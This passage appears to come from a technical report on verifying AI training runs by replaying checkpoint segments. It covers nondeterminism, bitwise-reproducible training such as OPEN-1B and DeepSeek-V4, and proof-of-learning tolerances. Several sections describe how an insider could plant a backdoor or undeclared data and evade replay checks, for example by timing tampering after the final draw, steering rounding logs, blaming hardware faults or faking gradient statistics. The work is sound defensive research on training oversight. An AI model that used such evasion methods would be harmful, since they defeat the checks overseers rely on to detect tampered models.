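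The original team could also delete checkpoints early. *SciCheck* draws segments after every pass through the data and lets the trainer delete the others, which cut checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the total number of draws is fixed and public, an insider can wait for the last draw and then tamper with the rest of the run. Keeping every checkpoint until the final draw avoids that risk but takes the full 12 PB of storage for a trillion-parameter run with 1,000 checkpoints. The second team would need to copy only a small part of that. For each segment it replays, it needs the 12 TB starting state and the batches, plus the hash of the end state if replays are exact, or 4 TB of end weights if they are not.

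## Why two honest runs of the same recipe differ

With ordinary training software, an honest replay usually does not reproduce the recorded weights exactly, because rounding errors depend on the order of operations. That order can change between runs, even on the same machine.

### A sum with two answers

Many developers train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. The sum of 256, 1 and 1 therefore depends on which addition comes first:

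(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

In the first line, 257 lies halfway between 256 and 258. The standard rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0, which here is 256, so the first 1 is lost. The second 1 is lost in the same way. In the second line, the two 1s are added together first, and adding their sum to 256 gives 258. The chip has worked correctly in both cases.

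Using more digits reduces the problem. Nvidia's matrix units add up products in a 32-bit format, where the same loss first happens at 16,777,216. But small errors matter more when large numbers cancel. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which two Nvidia chips multiplied the same two lists of four numbers. The correct answer was 0.002. The A100 returned 0.0020 and the L40S returned 0. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which researchers repeatedly trained the same image network with identical settings. Higher precision reduced the variation between runs but did not eliminate it.

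### Differences on the same machines

A graphics chip adds a long list of numbers by splitting it among thousands of parallel lanes and then combining the partial sums. Matrix multiplications, the loss and the gradient all contain such sums. If the program fixes the order in which the partial sums combine, the result repeats on that chip. Some programs instead use atomic additions because they are faster. Many lanes add to the same number in memory, one at a time, in whatever order they finish. That order depends on timing, which varies from run to run.

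In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) report that their runs diverged from the first step onward. They suspect this kind of addition in the gradient calculation for attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. They did not isolate it from other possible causes.

The small programs that run on a graphics chip are called kernels, and a training framework often has several for the same operation. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the framework may choose among them during the run, depending on the hardware, batch size and number format. The kernels are mathematically equivalent but often add numbers in different orders. Some libraries time several kernels at the start and keep the fastest, so a chance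 delay can change which one is used.

In large runs, each machine computes a gradient for its share of the batch, and the machines then add these gradients together over the network. The order of that sum can vary too if the software does not fix it. Even when the order is fixed, using a different number of machines changes how the numbers are grouped. OPEN-1B's data stream gives 24 chips the same batch as 48, but each of the 24 adds up twice as many text windows before the results are combined, so the rounding differs.

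### Differences between kinds of hardware

Changing the hardware adds further differences, several of which Donaghy and colleagues had to remove for OPEN-1B. One arises in the common calculation a × b + c, which a chip can do in a single instruction that rounds once, or as a separate multiplication and addition that each round. In bfloat16, 1.0078125 × 1.0078125 − 1.015625 gives about 0.00006 with one rounding and 0 with two. The compiler chooses the method, and its choice may differ between chips.

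Chips also differ in how they treat numbers extremely close to zero. Calculating with these numbers is slow, so Apple's graphics chips replace them with zero. Ordinary processors and Nvidia's chips keep them by default.

Random numbers cause a much larger difference. An ordinary processor, an Nvidia chip and an Apple chip produce three different sequences from the same seed. Even on one Nvidia chip, the random number that a given weight receives can depend on how the program divides the work. Two runs that use different random numbers diverge immediately.

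### Expert routing

Some models contain discrete choices that can turn a rounding error into a large difference. A mixture-of-experts model has many small sub-networks, called experts, in each of several layers. For every token, a router scores each such layer's experts and selects the few with the highest scores. If two experts are almost tied for the last place, a difference in the final digit can change which one is selected. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a post-training system, gives the example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 in one program and to experts 2 and 8 in another with the same weights. The switch changes the layer's output and, during training, which expert's weights are updated.

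Ma, Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with one program, then passed the same text through a separate training program. About 10% of the routers' selections differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The two programs' token probabilities differed about 2.4 times as much as they did for a comparable model without experts. Making the training program reuse the first program's choices of experts removed most of that excess. These two programs do their arithmetic quite differently, so a replay with the original team's own software should switch experts less often.

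### Hardware faults

A defective chip can return a wrong result without any error message, a malfunction, unlike a rounding difference, that engineers call silent data corruption. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, quote rates reported by two developers. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to such faults in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 chips. Google estimated that one such event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. Meta's figure includes only faults that stopped the run and were traced to their cause, so the real number may be higher.

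The same researchers obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed its tests. They trained identical models on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. Their software was deterministic and the healthy machines produced identical results, so any difference came from a fault. On the worst machine, the error in the gradient reached 5.1% of the gradient's size. In pretraining, the faulty machines' loss curves looked the same as the healthy one's, but their weights drifted away. One machine's weights matched for 450 steps before drifting.

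The weights drifted at similar rates on most of the machines, even though some machines produced errors far more often than others. The researchers infer that a fault mainly starts the divergence and that training itself then increases it. Faults can still do serious damage. In one fine-tuning run, the loss rose suddenly near the end, and the resulting model answered no test questions correctly. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) also found that faults can cause lasting divergence in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. It recommends detecting suspicious updates and recomputing the latest step.

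Detectors don't catch every hardware fault. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes a detector that caught 71% of the faults injected into one small language model and 63% in another. It caught fewer than half of the faults that altered only ten numbers. An honest training record may therefore contain a segment that no healthy machine can reproduce. The second team can rule out a fault on its own side by replaying the segment on several machines, but it may be unable to show afterwards that one of the original chips failed. An insider who altered a segment could then plausibly blame a hardware fault.

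### How a small difference grows

Suppose two runs differ in the last digit of a few weights after the first step. In the second step, they compute gradients from slightly different weights, so the gradients and updates differ too. Each step carries the accumulated difference forward and adds new rounding differences.

AdamW can enlarge a difference on its first step, which moves nearly every weight up or down by the full learning rate η. If a weight's gradient is so close to zero that rounding determines its sign, the two runs move that weight in opposite directions and finish the step 2η apart.

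In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied how small differences grow during training, separately from other noise. They trained a network with deterministic software, copied it, changed one copy slightly, and continued training both on the same batches. In a small image network, changing a single weight at the start was enough to lead the copies to distinct solutions. Blending the two sets of final weights showed this, because the blends had a higher loss than either network. The same small changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. The distance between the weights did not grow exponentially, although a simple theory of unstable systems predicts that it would.

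If large language models behave similarly, the earliest segments of a run will be the hardest to replay closely. Fine-tuning was generally more stable than training from random weights, but for some language models, longer pretraining made fine-tuning more sensitive to small changes.

### Measured drift in language models

Chang and colleagues measured the drift in a language model with one billion parameters. They pretrained it three times for 100 steps each, with the same starting weights, data order, code and settings. Two runs used the same machine, and the third used another machine with the same type of chip. They measured drift as the distance between the weights of two runs, divided by the overall size of the weights.

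After one step, this relative distance was 0.0000025, and at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights already differed. After 100 steps, it was 0.019 on the same machine and 0.020 between machines, so changing machines hardly mattered. The logged loss, which the program printed to four digits, first differed at step 7 or later in every comparison, and at step 26 or later in one of them.

The team also trained the model twice in full, for 69,369 steps on 100 billion tokens. By step 2,500, the weights of these two reruns were 85% as far apart as those of two runs with different seeds. By the end, they were 93.5% as far apart, with a relative distance of 1.32 compared with 1.42 for different seeds. The gap grew about 7,600-fold in the first 100 steps of the short test, but only about 70-fold from there to the end of a full run. The original model, which another team had trained on different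 hardware, ended about as far from the reruns as they were from each other.

All these models were about equally good at predicting text. After step 10,000, the reruns' loss on text held back from training stayed within 0.011 of the average loss of three original runs with different seeds. Those three runs differed from that average by up to 0.0083.

Their behaviour on particular prompts differed more. The researchers gave every base model the same safety training and recorded how often it complied with each of 3,212 harmful requests, all worded to get past refusals. For models from pretraining runs with identical inputs, as in an honest rerun, these rates had an average correlation of 0.844, only slightly higher than the 0.814 for runs with different seeds. The correlation was 0.985 for models that shared a base model but saw the post-training data in a different order.

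Repeated post-training runs stayed much closer together. Two runs with the same base model and seed ended about a fifth as far apart as two with different data orders. The team then repeated 12 post-training runs with the stored values divided differently among the chips, which changed the order and grouping of the sums. The weights still differed, but any difference in the models' compliance rates was too small for the measurement to detect.

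None of these runs used deterministic settings, so the figures show how much runs differ in ordinary practice rather than the smallest difference achievable. They also come from a model far smaller than frontier models. Still, they show that comparing final weights directly is nearly useless after full pretraining on ordinary software, because an honest rerun ends almost as far from the original as a run with another seed, and a run that included a few undeclared documents could end just as far away.

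Replaying a segment is more informative than rerunning the whole recipe because it starts from the recorded weights and differences have less time to grow. The result will still rarely match the original exactly, so the second team has to remove the differences or decide how large a difference to accept.

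## Making a training run repeat bit for bit

The original team can prevent differences between honest runs by fixing, before training, how the software and hardware carry out each calculation. If the second team has different chips, someone also has to deal with differences in how the two sets of chips round and add numbers.

### Deterministic settings on identical hardware

PyTorch has a deterministic mode, which swaps operations whose results can vary between runs for versions that repeat exactly. If no such version exists, PyTorch stops with an error, as *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains. Such guarantees are narrow. For example, Intel's math library for CPUs returns identical results only while the program, the type of processor instructions and the number of parallel threads stay the same. Intel warns that keeping the instruction type constant can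 more than halve the speed.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, used deterministic settings to train the same models repeatedly on one type of Nvidia chip and got identical results. When they used three types of chip with the same software, seed and settings, each type produced a different model. The three versions of an image classifier scored 89.9%, 90.2% and 90.7% on the test images.

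Much of the slowdown from determinism comes from the gradient calculation for attention. A deterministic version makes the chip's parallel threads add in a fixed order, so some have to wait. *DASH* (2026) reports that this can reduce the speed of the gradient calculation by 37.9% in FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program. Its method rearranges the work so that threads wait less, which made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times faster. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports a speed loss of up to 25% for the newer FlashAttention-4. A whole training step should lose a smaller share of its speed, unless its other operations slow down as much.

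At least one developer close to the frontier, the Chinese company DeepSeek, has built a deterministic training system. Its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek wrote deterministic kernels for the whole system. For the attention gradient, each processing unit on the chip adds up its own share in separate memory, and a final step combines the shares in a fixed order. In the expert layers, chips sending results to the same chip used to compete for space in its memory. The new software works out the order beforehand and gives each sender its own space.

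DeepSeek also wanted its kernels to be batch-invariant, meaning that a token's result does not depend on the other text in the batch. Nvidia's standard matrix library could not provide this, so DeepSeek replaced it throughout with its own. DeepSeek describes the overall slowdown as minimal, and says it wanted to make debugging easier, trace sudden jumps in the loss, and keep post-training consistent. A second team with the same machines and software could use the same kernels to replay a run.

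Batch invariance matters for reinforcement learning because one program usually generates the text and another trains on it. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, the company Thinking Machines Lab produced identical answers in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model in 2025, with a slowdown of about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, reduced the slowdown to about 34% and extended the method to reproducible reinforcement learning. *Detent* (2026) lists several other projects that make the generating and training programs agree exactly.

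### Rounding logs for a different type of chip

Srivastava and colleagues devised a way for a second team to repeat a run on another type of chip. The original team calculates in 64-bit numbers and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits. The chips usually disagree only in the last digits of the 64-bit result, so rounding removes the difference. Rounding fails when the two results lie on opposite sides of the halfway point between two 32-bit numbers.

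Suppose both teams round to two decimal places. The original team's chip computes 0.12499, which rounds to 0.12, and the second team's chip computes 0.12501, which rounds to 0.13. If the original team records that it rounded down, the second team can round down too, and both continue with 0.12.

But the second team can't copy every rounding direction. Suppose the original team's chip computes 0.12001 and the second team's chip computes 0.11999. Both results round to 0.12, the first by rounding down and the second by rounding up. If the second team copied the original direction, it would round down to 0.11. The original team therefore writes "ignore" in the log whenever its result is already close to the rounded number. To decide what counts as close, it needs an upper limit on how much two chips' results can differ.

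The researchers tested every pairing of three types of Nvidia chip. They trained an image model with 23 million parameters from scratch and fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model. In every case the second run reproduced the first exactly. When they rounded without using the log, the runs diverged. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the original team and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the second. The researchers also had to write their own version of dropout, because PyTorch's random generator could give different numbers from the same seed.

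The main drawback is the size of the log. It has an entry for every number each layer outputs, although the second team needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step. Each entry has three possible values, so five entries fit into one byte. After further compression, the GPT-2 log took about 20 MB per step in a test with only 512 tokens per step. If the log grows in proportion to the number of tokens, a step with 4.7 million tokens, which OPEN-1B used for most of its run, would need about 180 GB, even for a model as small as this GPT-2.

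*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) raises two further objections. Nothing guarantees that differences between the chips' results will stay within the digits that rounding removes. The method also requires more precise arithmetic than the finished model needs, whereas developers prefer less precise arithmetic because it is faster. The paper also criticises the size of the log, but understates the problem because it mistakenly attributes the log to a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters.

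The log also gives an insider something new to manipulate. An insider who knows which chip the second team will use can find the results that the two chips would round differently and choose which way each one is rounded. With *n* such results, the insider can choose among 2ⁿ possible models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would not let someone plant a backdoor of their choice, because every one of those models comes from the declared data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to future work. At a minimum, the second team should follow the log only where its own result is close to the halfway point. Otherwise, a false log could push any number up or down by one rounding step.

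### Imitating a graphics chip on an ordinary processor

A second team could instead simulate the original team's chip in software. Hawkeye, a program by Badash and colleagues, reproduces the arithmetic of Nvidia's matrix units on a CPU. The original team doesn't have to keep a log or train at higher precision, but the second team has to know which chip the original run used.

Nvidia does not fully document how its matrix units add and round, so the researchers worked it out by testing the units with chosen numbers. A matrix unit adds 16 products to a running total. To find the order, the researchers made a group of these terms very large, with opposite signs so that they cancelled, and made the other terms tiny. If the unit adds up the group separately, the large numbers cancel before the tiny ones are added, and the result is the same as if the group had been zero. If it mixes them, the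 tiny numbers are lost to rounding and the result changes. The researchers repeated this for every possible group.

Hawkeye found that an A100 adds the first eight products to the running total, then adds the other eight to that result. The newer H100 adds all 16 at once and keeps 25 binary digits instead of 24. Both chips cut off the digits they cannot keep instead of rounding to the nearest number. With these rules, Hawkeye matched the real chips on all 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 blocks.

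Hawkeye is slow, however. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took about 48 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor when the program simulated an H100 working in bfloat16. At that speed, the arithmetic in a single training step of OPEN-1B would take about seven months. The researchers have not yet optimised the program and suggest that a version for graphics chips could be faster.

A second team would also need to know how each kernel splits a large multiplication into blocks and combines the results. Badash and colleagues have not yet applied Hawkeye to a whole model, to attention or to a run on many machines. The original run must also be deterministic, because no imitation of the chip can recover an order of additions that depended on chance timing. If the two methods were used together, a developer could train with deterministic kernels at nearly full speed, and an outsider with different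 hardware could still check a step exactly.

### Fixing the order of every operation

The most thorough approach is to define every operation so that all hardware has to carry it out in the same way. Microsoft's RepDL library took this approach in 2023, and the company Gensyn developed it further in a library called RepOps. Arun and colleagues explain how RepOps multiplies matrices. Each number in the result is a sum of products:

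Cᵢⱼ = Aᵢ₁B₁ⱼ + Aᵢ₂B₂ⱼ + … + AᵢₖBₖⱼ

The chip can compute different entries of C in any order, or all at once, because none depends on another. Within one entry, it has to add the products from left to right. This leaves plenty of parallel work in a large matrix but much less in a small one.

The first version of RepOps supported only 32-bit numbers and a single graphics chip. With it, training a language model with about one billion parameters took 67% longer than with ordinary PyTorch on an A100, and 374% longer on the older T4. The PyTorch runs also used 32-bit numbers, so these figures understate the slowdown for the many developers who train in faster 16-bit formats.

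### OPEN-1B

OPEN-1B, which Donaghy and colleagues released in September 2026, extended this method to a whole pretraining run. The Gensyn team trained the 1.61-billion-parameter model on six machines with eight H100 chips each. The run covered 400 billion tokens and took 29.5 days, including 27.8 days of training. Gensyn published the checkpoints, the data, the training code, and a tool for replaying any step on Nvidia or Apple graphics chips or on ordinary processors.

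To make such different chips agree, the team often had to restrict the more capable ones. RepOps replaces numbers extremely close to zero with zero on every chip, as Apple's graphics chips do, and never combines a multiplication and an addition into one instruction. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the position where the number will go, so the result doesn't depend on how the chip splits up the work. Ordinary processors divide and round correctly, but Nvidia's software multiplies by a rounded value of one over the divisor, which can change the last digit. The team therefore made every device multiply by the same stored number.

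Communication between chips needed its own rules. Nvidia's standard software can add gradients in an order that depends on how the machines are connected. When the researchers added the same gradients on one device, the result agreed to about 11 decimal places but was not identical. They replaced the software with a two-stage method. Within each machine, the program adds the contributions of the eight chips in numerical order. It then combines the six machines in pairs. If g₁ to g₆ are their gradients, it computes

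((g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄)) + (g₅ + g₆)

A single device can therefore repeat a step by doing the work of all 48 chips one after another. For most of the run, a replay goes like this:

1. The device loads the full training state from before the step and the 1,152 text windows that the step used.
2. It takes the 24 windows that went to the first chip, processes them four at a time, and adds up their gradients.
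3. It does the same for the next chip and adds the result to a running total, until it has covered the eight chips of the first machine.
4. It repeats this for the other five machines and combines the six totals in the order shown above.
5. It applies the optimizer and hashes the new state for comparison with the published hash.

The device never has to hold all six machine totals in memory, because it can combine some pairs before it computes the rest. For most of the original run, a typical step took 28 seconds on 48 chips. At the same speed per chip, replaying one step takes about 22 minutes on one H100, and longer on a cheaper device. The team does not report how much of the run outsiders have replayed.

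### What exactness cost OPEN-1B

Donaghy and colleagues compared RepOps with a well-optimised PyTorch version of the same model. They also compared the 8-bit version that they used for the real run with a 16-bit version. None of these speeds includes the time for hashing:

| Tokens per second | PyTorch, 16-bit | RepOps, 16-bit | RepOps, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 288,000 | 23,600 | 42,100 |
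| Six machines | 1,136,000 | 129,100 | 217,500 |

On one machine, RepOps was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch in its 16-bit version and 6.8 times slower in its 8-bit version. On six machines, the 8-bit version was 5.2 times slower. The gap narrowed mainly because the network between the machines was slow, which slowed PyTorch more than RepOps. On a faster network, the gap would probably be closer to 6.8 times.

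Each step of the real run included six seconds of hashing. With that time counted, six machines processed 169,400 tokens per second, about 6.7 times fewer than with PyTorch. The hashes are for the audit, and the run would repeat exactly without them.

The slowdown from fixing the order of communication grew as the team added machines. Combining gradients took 1.13 times as long as with Nvidia's software on two machines, 1.59 times as long on four and 3.54 times as long on six. Part of the jump at six comes from the pairing scheme, which works best when the number of machines is a power of two.

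The team chose 8-bit training to reduce the slowdown. Most of its large matrix products use whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order, so Nvidia's matrix units can work at high speed and still give the same result on different chips. Hawkeye showed that the units in different chips add and round 16-bit numbers differently, which probably explains why the 16-bit version of RepOps was so slow.

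Such coarse numbers made the model worse. After 400 billion tokens, its loss was about 0.2 nats higher than the 16-bit PyTorch version's, which means it typically assigned about 18% less probability to the correct next token. The 16-bit version of RepOps should avoid this increase in loss, but on six machines it ran at about 60% of the 8-bit version's speed.

Low precision also made training unstable. In early attempts, the gradients in the first part of the network grew more than a thousandfold after about 2,000 steps. The usual remedy is to round numbers up or down at random, which would have required another reproducible source of randomness. The team instead recalculated the spacing of the 8-bit numbers from the weights at every step, which took about 2% of the running time.

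### Does the whole system have to be exact?

A common objection is that exact replay requires every part of the training system to produce identical results, including the framework, the mathematics libraries, the compiler, the communication software, the data loader and every custom kernel. Some of this software belongs to vendors who do not publish the code, and any update could change the last digit of some calculation. On this view, exact replay would force developers to rebuild everything and then test it again after every change.

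OPEN-1B and DeepSeek-V4 show that developers can build such a system. Both teams replaced closed software where it caused trouble. DeepSeek did so for models of nearly frontier size and, by its own account, lost little speed. But DeepSeek needed determinism only on its own machines, while OPEN-1B needed identical results across different kinds of hardware, which caused most of its slowdown. The objection is therefore much weaker against re-execution by an internal second team with the same machines than by an outside auditor with different ones.

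Updates are also less of a problem for a replay than the objection suggests, because the second team needs the exact software versions that the original team used, not current ones. The original team can keep a complete copy of its software and list any updates it made during the run, so that the second team can replay each segment with the right version. The second team also needs suitable hardware. Without bitwise reproducibility or something like Hawkeye, nobody can check a deterministic run exactly once the last chips of its type are gone.

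The objection is strongest on maintenance. Developers constantly change their models, and each new kind of layer needs kernels that repeat exactly. DeepSeek, for instance, had to write a special summing step for a small matrix multiplication in one of its new components. *LLM-42* (2026), which studies deterministic text generation, observes that this approach requires developers to maintain a second set of kernels solely for determinism. Making those kernels fast takes further work for each model and type of hardware. A developer that wants determinism for debugging, as DeepSeek did, already has a reason to do this work. Agreement across different hardware is less useful for debugging, so developers may be reluctant to work on it unless there is demand for outside checks.

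### What an exact match proves

If a replayed step matches bit for bit, the recorded result is exactly what the declared code produces from the recorded starting state and batch. An insider could not have added a document to that batch or altered the weights afterwards, even slightly, without changing the hash. The second team does not have to judge how much difference is acceptable. If the hashes differ, it can look for a hardware fault, a wrong software version or tampering.

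Donaghy and colleagues write that the single hash at the end of the run proves the model was trained exactly as declared. But an insider can also hash an invented history, so the proof has to come from the replays. It covers the whole run only if somebody has replayed every step and checked that the seed produces the starting weights.

It also depends on RepOps, which remains Gensyn's proprietary library. Like Thompson's compiler, the library could contain hidden code that changes the original run and the replay in the same way. Bitwise reproducibility allows a check for this that ordinary training does not. Once the rules specify every addition and rounding, a separate group can write its own library from them. Its results should match those of RepOps exactly, and a difference would reveal an error or hidden code in one of the two libraries.

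OPEN-1B is much smaller and simpler than a frontier model. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has about 1,000 times as many parameters, although it uses only 49 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. If computation is proportional to the parameters used per token times the number of tokens, its pretraining took about 2,500 times as much computation as OPEN-1B's. OPEN-1B also has no expert layers, and Gensyn's published record covers only pretraining. Nobody has yet shown that different kinds of hardware can reproduce a frontier-scale run bit for bit, or that the extra communication overhead would stay manageable on thousands of chips.

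## Replaying segments and accepting small differences

If the original team used ordinary software, a replay will rarely match the team's record exactly. The second team can still check the run by replaying short segments and accepting any result close enough to the recorded weights. The allowed difference has to be large enough to accept honest runs but small enough to reject false ones.

### Proof-of-learning

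Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed the method that later schemes build on. As the original team trains, it logs:

- the weights after every *k* steps
- the list of data items in each batch
- a hash of those items
- the settings for each step, such as the learning rate

The team encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The team can keep the data private until the verifier asks for particular batches, because the hashes prevent it from substituting different ones.

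To check a segment, the second team loads the recorded weights Wₜ and trains for *k* steps on the recorded batches. This gives new weights W′ₜ₊ₖ, which it compares with the recorded Wₜ₊ₖ. The segment passes if

d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where d is a distance and δ is the tolerance. A common choice for d is the l2 norm of the difference: subtract the two sets of weights, square each difference, add the squares and take the square root.

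The algorithm saves weights but not optimizer state, which is enough to replay the plain gradient descent in the paper's equations but not AdamW. Accepting small differences also allows checkpoints to be stored at lower precision. Jia and colleagues halved their storage by saving 32-bit weights as 16-bit numbers, and report that this added very little error.

### Reproduction error and reference distance

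The reproduction error is the distance between the replayed weights and the recorded ones. Honest training also produces some error, so δ must be larger than the largest such error.

To find an upper limit, Jia and colleagues train two models independently. Both have the same design and dataset, but they start from different random weights and receive different batches. The distance between the finished models is the reference distance, d_ref. If δ were as large as d_ref, the second team could accept a model from an unrelated run. The tolerance must therefore satisfy

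largest honest reproduction error < δ < d_ref

The wider this gap is, the further below d_ref the second team can set δ without rejecting honest work.

The researchers measured the gap on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Each run went through the images 200 times, which took 78,000 steps. The repeats used the same starting weights, batches and settings as the original:

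| Length of each replay | Largest reproduction error, as a fraction of d_ref (l2 norm) |
|---|---|
| One step | 0.001 |
| Whole run | 0.96 |
| Whole run, with deterministic operations | 0.57 |

After a whole run, an honest repeat was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model was, which left hardly any room to set δ between the two distances. PyTorch's deterministic operations reduced the error to 0.57, but they slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. They did not help with a larger network, ResNet-50, probably because they did not remove its main source of randomness. Srivastava and colleagues later got identical models by using deterministic settings on one type of chip, so the remaining error of 0.57 was probably due to the software of the time.

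### How long a segment can be

These results favour short segments, but replaying single steps would require a checkpoint at every step. On CIFAR-10, segments of up to one pass through the data, or 390 steps, still had a smaller error than the deterministic repeat of the whole run. Developers of such models often save a checkpoint after each pass anyway, so Jia and colleagues conclude that their method need not add to storage. This doesn't transfer directly to large language models, which may be trained on most of their data only once, so their developers have to choose a segment length in steps instead.

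The paper also gives a theoretical reason for checking short segments. It treats each step as the exact update plus a small random error from the hardware and software. If those errors are independent and always follow the same distribution, the run's entropy, a logarithmic measure of how many paths the training could take, grows in proportion to the number of steps. The number of possible paths therefore grows exponentially, which explains why a long run is so hard to repeat. Since this doesn't show how far apart the paths end, the limit on segment length has to come from measurements.

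As a rough guide for language models, the relative distance between reruns by Chang, Kuo and colleagues after the first 100 steps was only about 1.3% of that between finished models with different seeds. Differences between reruns of a 100-step segment would therefore be well below this reference distance. But weights usually move only a small part of the reference distance in 100 steps, so even an error of 1.3% of it could be a large share of the segment's movement.

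### From model thieves to insiders

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning mainly to settle who owns a model. Their adversary is a thief who has stolen the finished weights and falsely claims to have trained them. The thief doesn't have the original log or random choices, and so must invent a training history that ends at the stolen weights. By the paper's definition, the thief succeeds only if inventing this history takes less computation than honest training. Someone who carries out a complete training run and logs it truthfully gains nothing from the theft.

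Most of the paper's security argument is therefore about how much computation it takes to fake a training history. One way is to work backwards from the final weights, finding at each step some earlier weights that would have led to the later ones. The researchers conjecture that this always takes at least as much computation as training, and their experiments on small networks support the conjecture. A thief could also join two unrelated histories, but the weights would jump at the join. In the researchers' tests, the jump was about as large as the reference distance, which is why they replay the largest updates first.

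An insider who wants the delivered model to contain something that the declared inputs would not have produced already has the training budget, the seeds and the real history. This insider doesn't need to forge a proof with less compute than training takes, so the difficulty of doing that offers no protection. Checking the largest updates doesn't protect against the insider either, because the insider's change need not cause an unusually large update.

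The check on each segment still applies. If a segment replays within δ, its recorded end is within δ of what the declared code and data produce from its recorded start, regardless of who wrote the record or how much they spent on it. The second team can also still estimate how often honest segments would fail. But the check does not detect changes smaller than δ or cover segments that nobody replayed, and the starting weights need a separate check.

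Research on these schemes has continued to focus on model theft. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who stole a model rather than training it. It reports that the known weaknesses of replay-based schemes remain unfixed, and proposes a different test. The verifier constructs artificial data that would reproduce each claimant's training history, trains new models on that data, and accepts the claim whose data gives the most accurate models. The test works by comparing rival claims, but a second team checking an insider has only one log.

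### Two assumptions behind the check

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) identifies two assumptions that the check depends on. The first, reproducibility, is that an honest step and its replay never differ by more than a known bound. The second, representativeness, is that if any step in the run is false, at least one step in the replayed subset is false too.

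Both assumptions are hard to satisfy. The size of the noise can change during training, so a bound that fits one step may be too loose for another. Nobody knows how to find a representative subset smaller than the whole run, and if an insider alters a single segment, there is no reason for any other segment to fail. Drawing segments at random after sealing can give only a probability of catching the change. Fang and colleagues also showed experimentally that adversaries could defeat fixed thresholds and predictable selection of steps.

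Suppose the second team wants to accept 99% of honest repeats of a step and at most 1% of false versions. Fang and colleagues prove that there is a smallest threshold that meets the first goal, under mild conditions on the noise, and a largest threshold that meets the second. If the second threshold is lower than the first, no threshold can meet both goals. Both thresholds depend on the hardware, the software and the adversary's methods. Fang and colleagues leave the problem of calculating them open.

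As a partial remedy, they suggest scaling the threshold to the size of the update. Let *g* be the recorded update, meaning the recorded end weights minus the recorded start weights, and let *g*′ be the update from the replay. The step passes if

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where ‖g‖ is the length of *g* and α is a number that the second team chooses. A fixed δ can be larger than an entire small update, but this threshold shrinks with the update.

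The formula also limits how far the two updates can differ in direction. Fang and colleagues reason that noise in honest training should rarely change an update's direction by much, since training succeeds despite the noise. The angle between the updates must be less than 60 degrees with α = 1, and less than about 6 degrees with α = 0.1. In their tests, α = 1 stopped every attack known at the time, but 60 degrees is a wide angle, and they do not claim that the rule is optimal.

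### SciCheck

The replay test in *SciCheck* also divides the reproduction error by the distance the weights moved during the replay. If a trainer skips a segment and records the same weights for its start and end, the ratio is exactly 1, however little an honest run would have moved the weights.

The verifier sets the tolerance from a training run of its own. It replays segments of that run, finds the largest ratio and multiplies it by ten, with a minimum tolerance of 0.0001. If the original team supplied the noise measurements, it could exaggerate them to loosen the test.

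The experiments used three kinds of small network, with about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. One classified particle-physics data, one distinguished cats from dogs, and one learned to reconstruct handwritten digits. In the main experiment, the researchers produced 1,620 training runs for the verifier to judge. In the dishonest runs, they flipped the signs of some gradient values, corrupted part of the training data, or skipped the last part of training and invented the missing records. The verifier replayed ten segments of 50 steps from each run.

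It rejected every run with flipped gradients or corrupted data. Both kinds of tampering affected every step, so any segment could expose them. The only false runs it accepted were ones with skipped training:

| Share of training skipped | False runs accepted |
|---|---|
| 10% | 31–47% |
| 30% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0% |

Most of the false runs that passed did so because none of the ten replayed segments came from the skipped part. The verifier rejected 4.4% of the honest runs of the cat-and-dog network and no honest runs of the other two. The overall F1 scores, which combine the share of false runs caught with the share of rejections that were correct, were 0.966 for the physics network, 0.906 for cats and dogs, and 0.976 for digits. Rejecting every run would have scored 0.40.

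*SciCheck* also looks for anomalies in the gradient statistics that the original team reports, but most of its accuracy came from replay. When the researchers filled in skipped steps with slightly altered copies of real statistics, none of the statistical detectors they tried could distinguish the fabricated runs from genuine ones. An insider who can write the logs could produce convincing statistics the same way.

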